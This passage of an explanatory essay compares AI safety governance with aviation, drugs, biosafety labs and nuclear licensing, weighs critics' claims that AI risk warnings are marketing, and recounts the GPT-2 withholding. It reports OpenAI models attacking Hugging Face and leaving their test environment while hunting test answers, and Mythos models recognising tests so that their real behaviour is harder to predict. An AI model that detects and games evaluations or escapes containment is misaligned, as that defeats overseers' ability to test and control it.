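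The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, illustrates both points. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba. The airline grounded its fleet, made dozens of changes to address the most likely causes, and began flying again in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed all 56 people on board. Government engineers then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. The metal tore open after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The cause was fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated stress.

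De Havilland had tested for this. It had pressurised a section of cabin thousands of times without a failure, but an earlier test at a much higher pressure had accidentally strengthened the metal in that section, making it tougher than the aircraft that carried passengers. A redesigned model of the Comet flew the first transatlantic jet service for paying passengers in October 1958.

People in aviation could learn in this way because each crash was limited to one aircraft and the people near it. Investigators could recover the wreckage, and engineers could make later flights safer. The target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours came after decades of such lessons. Some AI failures also allow developers to learn. OpenAI changed its training and its safeguards after its models attacked Hugging Face. But nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone, and that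 is the failure LeCun is telling people not to worry about. His comparison is reassuring only if smaller failures come first and developers respond to them in time. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that smaller failures do come first, but it is harder to know whether developers will respond in time.

LeCun had already written on Facebook in 2016 that an AI takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off, and no brakes. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, replied that the worry was about AI that harms people incidentally while pursuing some other goal, not about malevolent AI, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain how this could happen. Suppose a system's choices set *n* variables, but its goal depends on only *k* of them. The system will often push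 the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the goal discourages it. A driverless taxi whose goal counted only journey time would take corners at whatever speed saved the most time, and its designers would have made only one mistake, leaving the passengers' comfort out of the goal.

### Bridges that don't fall down

In a well-known remark, Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, said that civil engineers call their work building bridges, not "building bridges that don't fall down", because nobody would want a bridge that falls down. He thought AI researchers should see their own work the same way.

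People have drawn opposite lessons from this. Some conclude that the label "AI safety" is redundant. They argue that a model that behaves badly is simply a bad model, so making it behave well is ordinary engineering and needs a separate team no more than keeping a bridge from falling down does. Pushmeet Kohli, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has described work on reliable AI in roughly these terms. Russell himself has suggested that the phrase "AI safety research" might one day be retired.

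Others conclude that the label is a sign of immaturity. On this view, AI researchers need it because they don't yet know how to make models do what people want, whereas bridge builders already know how to make bridges stand up. This is closer to what Russell meant by the remark, since he went on to call the problem difficult and unsolved and said that the field had left it off its agenda.

When the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in a storm in 1879 with a train on it, an inquiry found that the designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind pressure. Later bridge designers allowed for wind and added a margin for whatever else they might have missed. A beam that would break under 100 tonnes, and whose heaviest expected load is 40 tonnes, has a safety factor of 2.5. AI developers can't quote a comparable figure because nobody has defined what would count as the load on an AI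 system.

However, neither lesson quite follows from the remark. Mature fields have separate safety work too. In 1970, two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction, one in Wales and one in Melbourne, killing 39 people. A British inquiry then called for engineers outside the design team to check such designs. Airlines and drug companies also have safety departments, and few people take them as evidence that aviation or medicine is immature.

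A bigger problem with the first lesson is that an AI model's user and the public can want different things. A bridge that collapses doesn't work, so a customer who wants a working bridge and a public that wants a safe one are asking for nearly the same thing. But a model that helps a thief break into a bank is working well for the thief. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test, and a more capable model might have been better at the attack. As long as a model can become more useful to its user and more dangerous to everyone else at the same time, somebody has to work on reducing the danger, and it is reasonable to have a name for that work.

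### Medicines and approval before sale

People who compare AI to medicines usually want the seller to prove that the product is safe. Gary Marcus, for instance, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review before wide release, like those the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts.

Before an American drug company can sell a new drug, it has to convince the FDA that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. After laboratory and animal studies, the company normally tests the drug on people in three phases. It looks for safe doses in perhaps 20 to 100 volunteers, then tries the drug on up to several hundred patients, and finally compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand. If the FDA is convinced, it approves the drug with a label that describes the approved use. Doctors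 may still prescribe the drug for other uses ("off-label"), but the company generally can't advertise it for them.

The hospital's dosing tool could go through a similar trial. Researchers could give it to randomly chosen wards and compare how many patients received an overdose there and in the other wards. A general-purpose model is harder to test because it has no stated use, and therefore no condition to treat, no group of patients and no agreed measure of success. Nearly everything people do with a chatbot is off-label. A regulator could approve it for one use at a time, but customers could still use the same chatbot for everything else.

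Medicines differ from AI models in two more ways, even if somebody specifies what the model is for. An approved pill has the same ingredients next year, whereas developers replace their models every few months. And the patient who risks a drug's side effects is usually the person who hopes to benefit from it. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the victims are harmed without having benefited, and a trial of the model's users would not have counted them.

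Drug trials are also less conclusive than the comparison suggests. By the formula for failure-free trials, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect can't rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000. Regulators accept this because they keep collecting reports of side effects after approval and can take a drug off the market. A company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published.

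### When the danger comes before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) objects to the pattern of building a product, testing it and then deciding whether to release it. He argues that this works for car brakes because a faulty brake line doesn't threaten the public until the car is on the road, but he gives two reasons why it could fail for advanced AI.

One is that tests of a finished model may not show how it will behave later. Korzekwa cites a simulation of evolution in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He paused the simulation at every mutation, measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise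 the test environment and stop reproducing there. Drug researchers often hide from patients which treatment they are taking, but the drug itself can't detect a trial and act differently. Language models might, so researchers may need to hide tests from them. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

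Korzekwa's other reason is that AI can do harm during development. He warned in February 2023 that a model might escape its test environment by exploiting a weakness in the equipment or manipulating the people around it. He had only small examples then, such as a game-playing program that used a bug to raise its score. The later attack on Hugging Face is a much stronger example. It happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at sale would have taken effect too late.

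Korzekwa's argument is weaker against drug regulation than against product safety as he defines it. American drug companies need the FDA's permission to begin trials on people as well as to sell a drug, and an ethics board has to approve the trial plan. These rules exist because drugs can also do harm before release. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after their first dose of an experimental drug. A regulator could require similar permission before a developer trains a very capable model or gives it tools. Korzekwa says he is no expert on product safety rules and isn't criticising them in general, and he thinks rules of this kind could form part of a good system. Regulators would still need a way to contain a model during testing, and a test that the model couldn't recognise as one.

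### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Laboratories that study dangerous organisms face a similar problem, because their work is dangerous from the first day. American laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work at open benches with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for organisms such as the tuberculosis bacterium, which can cause serious disease when inhaled, and it requires two sets of doors and air that flows inward. At level 4, researchers handle Ebola in sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply.

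Anthropic borrowed the idea in September 2023 for its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy paired levels of capability with the protections they would require. The company has since changed what the term means. At first an ASL could describe either a model or its safeguards, and from October 2024 it described only the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, goes further and uses ASLs only for protections that already exist. Anthropic found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". (An earlier revision, in February, had also dropped its unconditional commitment to pause.)

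A laboratory director can look up which doors and suits a biosafety level requires, but a developer who follows the current policy mostly has to make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. The policy suggests measures that the argument will probably need. This approach is closer to a safety case than to a biosafety level, which may be an improvement, since a fixed list could soon be out of date. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has done enough.

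#### What fixes a level

Biologists choose a biosafety level by considering how the organism spreads, how ill it makes people, whether there is a treatment and what work is planned. They may raise the level for an experiment that throws droplets into the air. They can base these decisions on records of real infections.

Anthropic uses capability thresholds. A model reaches the lower biological threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model underlying both had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

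Two months later, the evidence on Mythos 5.2 included reports by teams who used the model for research on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", and that nobody knows what score would have led to a different answer. Manheim made the same objection to testing without a standard. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with another threshold in February 2026, when it wrote that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

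That other threshold is for AI that speeds up AI research, and its current definition does include a number. The company will consider it met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and makes the programs 3 times as efficient, models improve as if they had 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power. Yearly gains multiply, so at double speed the figure is 9 × 9 = 81.

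Even with a number, people can disagree. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, but Mowshowitz thought the estimate made it impossible for the company to be confident of that. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and what it expected from future models rather than by what it had observed in current ones.

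#### Who assigns it and who inspects

Laboratories have more discretion than the comparison might suggest. Two federal health agencies publish the manual that recommends biosafety levels for common organisms, but it is only advice, and the laboratory's director and its institution's biosafety committee decide how to apply it. Guidelines for federally funded work with altered genes have long required at least two members of that committee to come from outside the institution. But laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms and toxins, such as Ebola virus and anthrax, must register with a federal programme that inspects them and can stop their work.

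At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, and staff can report violations anonymously.

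Outsiders have a smaller role. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also ask for one. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and excludes anyone who has a financial interest in the company. Reviewers may publish their criticisms, but they can't stop a release. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make safety arguments and which arguments are good enough, so it doesn't claim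 that its scheme replaces an inspector.

Inspections and containment levels don't guarantee safety in biology either. In June 2014 a high-containment laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one of the agencies behind the manual, sent anthrax samples to laboratories with less protection because its staff believed, without checking well enough, that they had killed the bacteria. The receiving laboratories' containment levels were suitable only if the bacteria were dead. Dozens of people may have been exposed, although nobody fell ill. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by wrongly placing a model below a threshold, and it would have more trouble finding the error because it has no comparably direct test.

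### The comparisons side by side

The arrangements in the table are those of the United States, with power reactors added from the nuclear comparison.

| Technology | Source of harm | Who certifies | Evidence required | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Failures of parts, software or crew | The FAA, for each design | Failure analysis, ground and flight tests, records of software development | Developers' safety cases, without a certifier |
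| Bridges | Loads, wind, wear or design errors | Licensed engineers and the public owner | Calculations with a safety margin, tests of materials, regular inspections | None; nobody has defined the load or the margin |
| Medicines | Side effects, or treatment that doesn't work | The FDA, for each stated use | Controlled trials, factory inspections, reports after sale | Possible for narrow medical tools, but not for a general-purpose model |
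| High-risk biology laboratories | Infection or escape | The institution, plus a federal programme for listed organisms | Knowledge of the organism, assessment of the work, proof that containment functions | Anthropic's thresholds and ASLs, which the company applies to itself |
| Power reactors | Release of radioactive material | The NRC, for each plant | Analysis of possible accidents and of the plant's defences | No licence that depends on a comparable analysis |

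## Whether warnings of danger help to sell AI

Drug companies list the side effects of their pills because regulators require it. AI developers have to list risks in a prospectus, but they volunteer most of their other warnings, and critics have looked for a commercial reason for doing so.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021. He defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel's essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, was about professors and journalists rather than companies. He thought many of them believed whatever a startup said about its own powers and only changed the tone from hopeful to frightened. Someone who says that Facebook's targeted advertising swung an election, for instance, is also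 telling advertisers that it works. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* credits the journalist Joseph Bernstein with a similar observation.

Vinsel wanted critics to spend their time on harms that already exist. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained again in 2024 that progressive academics preferred to study technologies few people used yet.

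People now apply the word "criti-hype" to companies that warn about their own products. A warning is criti-hype only if it accepts an inflated account of what the technology can do, so a critic who calls Amodei's warnings criti-hype would have to show that AI can't do what he fears. Pointing to Anthropic's share sale doesn't show this. Phillips (2026) makes much the same point to fellow left-wing writers in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, and adds that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is not that wolves don't exist.

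Seymour argues in Jacobin that the fears are inflated because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. When researchers speak of its goals, he thinks, they are describing a regular pattern in its output and then mistakenly treating that pattern as a cause. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his argument that the models that attacked Hugging Face only did what OpenAI had set them up to do. OpenAI had set them to hack, but not to leave the test environment, and the damage they could do didn't depend on whether they wanted anything, just as a faulty thermostat can start a fire without having goals.

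### Four ways a warning could pay

Critics have proposed at least four ways a company might gain from saying its product is dangerous. Each depends on a different audience reacting in a different way.

| How the warning would pay | Who has to react | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Danger implies power | Buyers and investors | People who read a warning think the product more capable, and pay more for it |
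| Distant danger distracts from present harm | The public, the press and legislators | Attention to present harms falls as attention to extinction rises |
| Danger justifies rules that favour large firms | Legislators | Large companies back rules that small rivals can't afford to follow |
| Admitting a fault earns trust | Sceptical listeners | People believe the company more on other subjects after the admission |

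Two of these claims conflict. If warnings are a distraction, they should keep regulators away, and Seymour writes that unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation. Sacks thinks the warnings are meant to bring regulation in. A company might want weak rules later to avoid strict ones now, which is close to what Kokotajlo suspects. But a critic who says this can count lobbying both for and against rules as evidence for the same charge, which makes the charge very hard to test.

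### Danger as proof of power

The oldest of the four charges against AI companies is that warnings of danger help sell AI by implying that it is powerful. On this view, customers will assume that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation can also handle routine work such as answering emails. Brian Merchant wrote in a Los Angeles Times column, quoted by Techdirt, that companies needn't worry about scaring off customers when they are selling "fearsome power". Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, extends the argument to investors in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end human history.

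Apple once sold a computer in this way. In September 1999 Steve Jobs, then its interim chief executive, said that the US government classed the new Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer and barred its export to more than 50 countries, according to HPCwire's *Apple Tries to Get G4 Export Ban Lifted* (1999). In Apple's television advertisement, set to the theme tune of *The Great Escape*, a narrator said that for the first time the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. He called computers with Intel's Pentium chips "harmless". Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* gives the script.

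The government had not classified the Power Mac G4 as a weapon. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* found that the computer had exceeded an export limit on processing speed, which was already due to rise, and that the problem lasted about four months. The limit also seems to have been narrower than Apple implied. TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz model at 2,775 million theoretical operations per second. By the Arms Control Association's figures, that was above the licensing level of 2,000 for military buyers in countries such as China and India, but below the level of 7,000 for civilian buyers there. A Pentium III managed about 1,300, roughly half the G4's speed.

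Apple evidently expected that labeling the G4 dangerous would help sell it. But the label came from the government, and Apple was trying to get the export restrictions lifted at the same time. Viewers of the advertisement also had no reason to fear that the computer would harm its owner.

This last difference matters a good deal for AI. A security firm might pay for a model that can find flaws in any web browser, because that is a useful skill. But a model that may ignore its user's instructions has a defect, and that makes it harder to sell, just as a guard dog that might bite the children is harder to sell than one that might bite a burglar. Coxon and Hubinger were mostly warning about this kind of defect.

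Serazio's own research also counts somewhat against him. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes show people using AI to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. If fear sold chatbots to the public, one would expect some of it to appear in the commercials. He could reply that commercials are for consumers and the essays about extinction are for investors, but his theory would then apply only to investors.

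### Experiments with warning labels

Psychologists have tested whether warnings attract people, but with films and food rather than AI. The "forbidden fruit" theory is that people want something more after a warning because they resent being told to avoid it. The "tainted fruit" theory is that people believe the warning and want it less.

Brad Bushman and Angela Stack compared the two theories in 1996, using labels on violent television films. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) lists the participants as 360 American college students, who read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films. According to Wren's summary of the study's three experiments in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, warning labels made students more interested in the violent films, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. Students who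 generally disliked being told what to do were particularly drawn to the labelled films. Labels that only gave information, such as that a film contained some violence, raised interest less than labels that also advised viewer discretion.

The comparison with plain information weakens the case that critics of AI companies could make from the first result. Amodei describes a danger and asks for laws, but he doesn't tell customers to stay away from Claude, so his readers have little advice to rebel against.

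Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, ran a similar test with cream cheese. Another 360 students saw the percentage of fat in each of three cheeses, the same figure with a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, or no label. They rated how much they wanted to taste each cheese, then chose one to eat. Students who saw the warning wanted the fatty cheese no more than those who saw no label, and were less likely to choose it. Bushman concluded that the warning had made people want the fatty cheese more, but he was comparing them with students who saw only the fat percentage. That difference was under a fifth of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant.

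Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments had exaggerated the effect, because the labels were in capitals and asterisks next to a few lines of plain text. They showed real DVD and video game covers to 322 children aged 9 to 11 and 335 aged 13 to 15. Only some covers carried the usual Dutch or European symbols for age limits, violence, sex and bad language. The symbols did not make the products more attractive. An earlier American study using real album covers had even found that warning labels put young people off.

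None of this closely resembles a company choosing an AI supplier. A better experiment would give business buyers or investors two versions of the same product announcement, one with a warning and one without, and ask how capable they think the product is and what they would pay. It would also have to test warnings about skill separately from warnings about disobedience, since the two might well have opposite effects.

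### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, is the best-known advocate of the charge of distraction. In *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024), she argues that people who fear AI ("doomers") and people who promote it ("boosters") are having a single conversation about the technology, which leaves out the people who build and sell AI and those it harms. Her main example is a TIME article about a report commissioned by the US government. The report recommended legal limits on the computing power used to train models and suggested possible jail terms for publishing the weights of powerful ones. Bender objected that it did not address the theft of creative work, the exploitation of workers who clean up AI output, or the environmental cost.

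She also thought it took a leap of imagination to believe that language models could be much more useful to an attacker than a web search, and a bigger one to believe that they could escape control. That skepticism looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face. But her charge of distraction can still hold if the danger is real, because a real danger can also draw attention away from another one.

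The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in any case.

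This is better evidence than critics or defenders have for any of the other three mechanisms, and it goes against the critics. However, it measures what readers worry about, and readers can worry about two things at once. Distraction might instead happen where space or time is limited, as on a newspaper's front page or in a congressional committee's hearings. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Soares went to Washington after Coxon's resignation to meet one member of Congress, and about six came through, "frantically asking a bunch of questions". Warnings can clearly change how legislators spend their time, but showing distraction would require knowing what those six would otherwise have been doing.

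Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI on the basis of the warnings, and has also campaigned for a halt to new data centres.

### Rules that only large firms can afford

Regulation can protect large companies even when everyone who supports it means well. Suppose a testing law costs each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and all of it for a startup that takes in $20 million. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, reports that the investor Michael Burry called the recent warnings "hype and puffery" and wondered why companies in a race would ask for rules. Goble suggests asking who could afford to comply with a proposed rule, which is more useful because people can examine this without guessing at motives.

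By that test the record is mixed. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic supported it, but a law that mostly exempts competitors would be an odd way to keep them out of the market. Support for licensing every developer, or for banning the publication of model weights, would be much more suspicious. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a fierce attack on Anthropic and the wider movement against AI risk, argues that open models and small companies are the real targets.

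A company that frightens legislators can't control how they respond. According to Phillips, the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime. The largest developers would lose the most from such a law. If they issued their warnings to get convenient regulation, they took a considerable risk.

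### Admitting a fault to win trust

In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, the columnist Parmy Olson gives a subtler explanation. She cites research going back to the 1940s showing that admitting the weaknesses of an argument can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. She thinks Altman learned this early. While running his first startup in his twenties, he told a Wall Street Journal reporter all about the privacy risks of its main product.

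The research she has in mind began with the US Army. Near the end of the Second World War, Carl Hovland and other psychologists played soldiers a radio talk arguing that the war with Japan would be long. A version that also mentioned reasons to expect a short war worked better on men who had expected a short war, and on those who had finished high school. The one-sided version worked better on men who already expected a long war.

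In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed the experiments and found that mentioning an objection helps mainly when the speaker also answers it. Advertisements that left the objection unanswered made the advertiser more believable but were no more persuasive.

Amodei's essays follow the more persuasive pattern, since they describe a danger and then a plan. Olson noticed that AI companies had begun to offer solutions with their warnings, such as Anthropic's plan to have software companies repair the flaws that its Mythos model could find. Hubinger, by contrast, admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning far more capable AI, which left the objection unanswered. His admission may have made him seem honest, but judging by O'Keefe's findings, it shouldn't have sold much.

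This mechanism has the strongest experimental support of the four, though none of the experiments was about AI. It is also the least damning, because an honest company would admit its faults too.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the whole family of theories is "clearly false". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, the leaders who give the warnings were giving them before they had companies, and the warnings would be an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot.

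#### Independent experts

Alexander relies first on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. The third, LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander points out that he runs a $3 billion AI company.

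A known weakness of surveys like this is that researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. About 15% of those invited took part in the group's previous survey, in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, from about 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even the lower figure is far too high to be explained by company publicists inventing the fear.

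The claim that outsiders are "just as worried" is harder to establish, because Alexander gives no matching figure for people inside the companies. Hinton is an imperfect example of an outsider, since he spent a decade at Google and left in 2023 to speak freely. Commercial interest can also favor dismissing the warnings, as in the case of LeCun, whose company is building an alternative to language models.

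The former employees are more persuasive, because someone who wanted to raise the share price would have kept their shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

#### Warnings that came before the companies

Amodei has a long record of discussing AI safety. In October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, he debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a disaster from superintelligent AI. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he wanted organisations working on AI to cooperate on safety even as their number grew.

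Alexander also retells a story from the New Yorker. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented a plan for a coalition of AI laboratories that would avoid an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money and how to win. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that talk of catastrophe was not an obvious way to raise money, since Brockman would then have had no reason to ask.

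Altman's early statements are more awkward for Alexander. In June 2015, six months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman told an audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He held the fear before he had an AI company, but he saw no conflict between the fear and the business.

The early warnings show that Amodei didn't make up his worry for the share sale. They don't explain why he voiced it so loudly in September 2026, but the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier could be a reason unrelated to the sale.

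#### A poor plot

The polls are the best support for Alexander's third point. Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and he reports that the chief executives of AI companies had become less popular than politicians. The pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival", and 80% expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act at once. AI companies would not want the public to hold these views, because they need permission to build data centres in people's towns.

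It is easy to agree that AI "could" pose a threat when the answer is only "somewhat likely", and Mowshowitz himself doubts that closer study would confirm the full shift. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. More importantly, the polls don't show that the warnings caused the hostility. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular" and links to a survey from June, before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. People also had other concerns, including their jobs and electricity bills.

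Polls of voters can't refute a theory about share sales, because a company can be unpopular with voters and still attractive to investors. Jacobin captioned a picture of the Terminator with the claim that the warnings haven't hurt business. This may be true, but sales could have grown because the models got better, and might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Mowshowitz also argues against the marketing theory on the grounds that AI companies, and Anthropic most of all, discourage their current staff from talking about extinction. A company that wanted the publicity would let them talk. He says this is why most of the people who gave interviews on the subject to Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had already left their companies. Seymour, by contrast, describes Hubinger's post as an officially approved statement. Companies usually restrict what employees say about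 anything, whether or not it helps sales, so the silence is only modest evidence against the idea that AI companies think more fear is always better for them.

### Sincere and profitable at once

Alexander's reply works best against people who think the executives are lying. Phillips reports that Seymour came close to saying this in a post on X, where he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. Seymour is more careful in his article, where he says he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not", and even Dossier says that most of the people it attacks are sincere. Their claim is about the effect of the warnings, so Amodei's views in 2013 don't answer it.

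Sincere belief can also help a business without anybody planning it. Seymour sums up the companies' reasoning as "the risk is the justification", meaning that careful people must build the technology before careless ones do. OpenAI was founded partly out of this kind of fear. Somebody who expects AI to be a minor convenience has little reason to start an AI company and would struggle to raise billions for one, so investors' money goes to people who think AI will transform or destroy the world. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly argues that the industry has come to believe its own myth.

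A reader still has to decide how much weight to give a warning from such a person. Suppose an informed, disinterested expert would sound the alarm 90% of the time if AI were very dangerous, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought the chance of great danger was 10% should raise it to 50% on hearing the alarm. Now suppose the speaker is a company leader, and there is an even chance that commercial interest would lead him to sound the alarm 90% of the time whether or not AI is very dangerous. Otherwise he would behave like the expert. An alarm is then 90% likely if the danger is real and 50% likely if it isn't, so the same listener should go from 10% to only about 17%.

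The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a commercial motive makes a warning weaker evidence of danger and can never make it evidence of safety.

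## Two models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

People can sometimes check a warning against what happened next, whatever the motive behind it. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld it from the public because of the harm people might do with it. Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. No major developer had done so in between, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark were among the seven people who wrote OpenAI's announcement, and they later co-founded Anthropic.

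### GPT-2 and fake text

GPT-2 wrote by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI was holding it back because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The applications it lists are misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing.

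OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 model, along with its training data and training code. It released a version about 8% as large, a technical paper and some samples of the full model's writing. The evidence it published was all about how well GPT-2 wrote. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, around half of the model's attempts were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. The announcement included no test of whether anyone could use the model to deceive real readers. OpenAI was fairly tentative about withholding it. The company called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and knew that some other researchers could build the same thing.

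Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he took the threat of disinformation seriously, but observed that the hard part of a technical advance is usually showing that it can be done. If so, OpenAI had already revealed a good deal by announcing its results. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research is sustainable only if researchers consider how people might misuse what they publish. Others objected more to the publicity than to the caution. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the "fanfare" in MIT Technology Review, while Clark defended the decision as a way to set a precedent.

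In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal with a "staged release". It published a version with 345 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August, and let selected partners study the larger versions before releasing them publicly. By August it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Two master's students at Brown University put their reproduction online that month. OpenAI released its own complete model in November.

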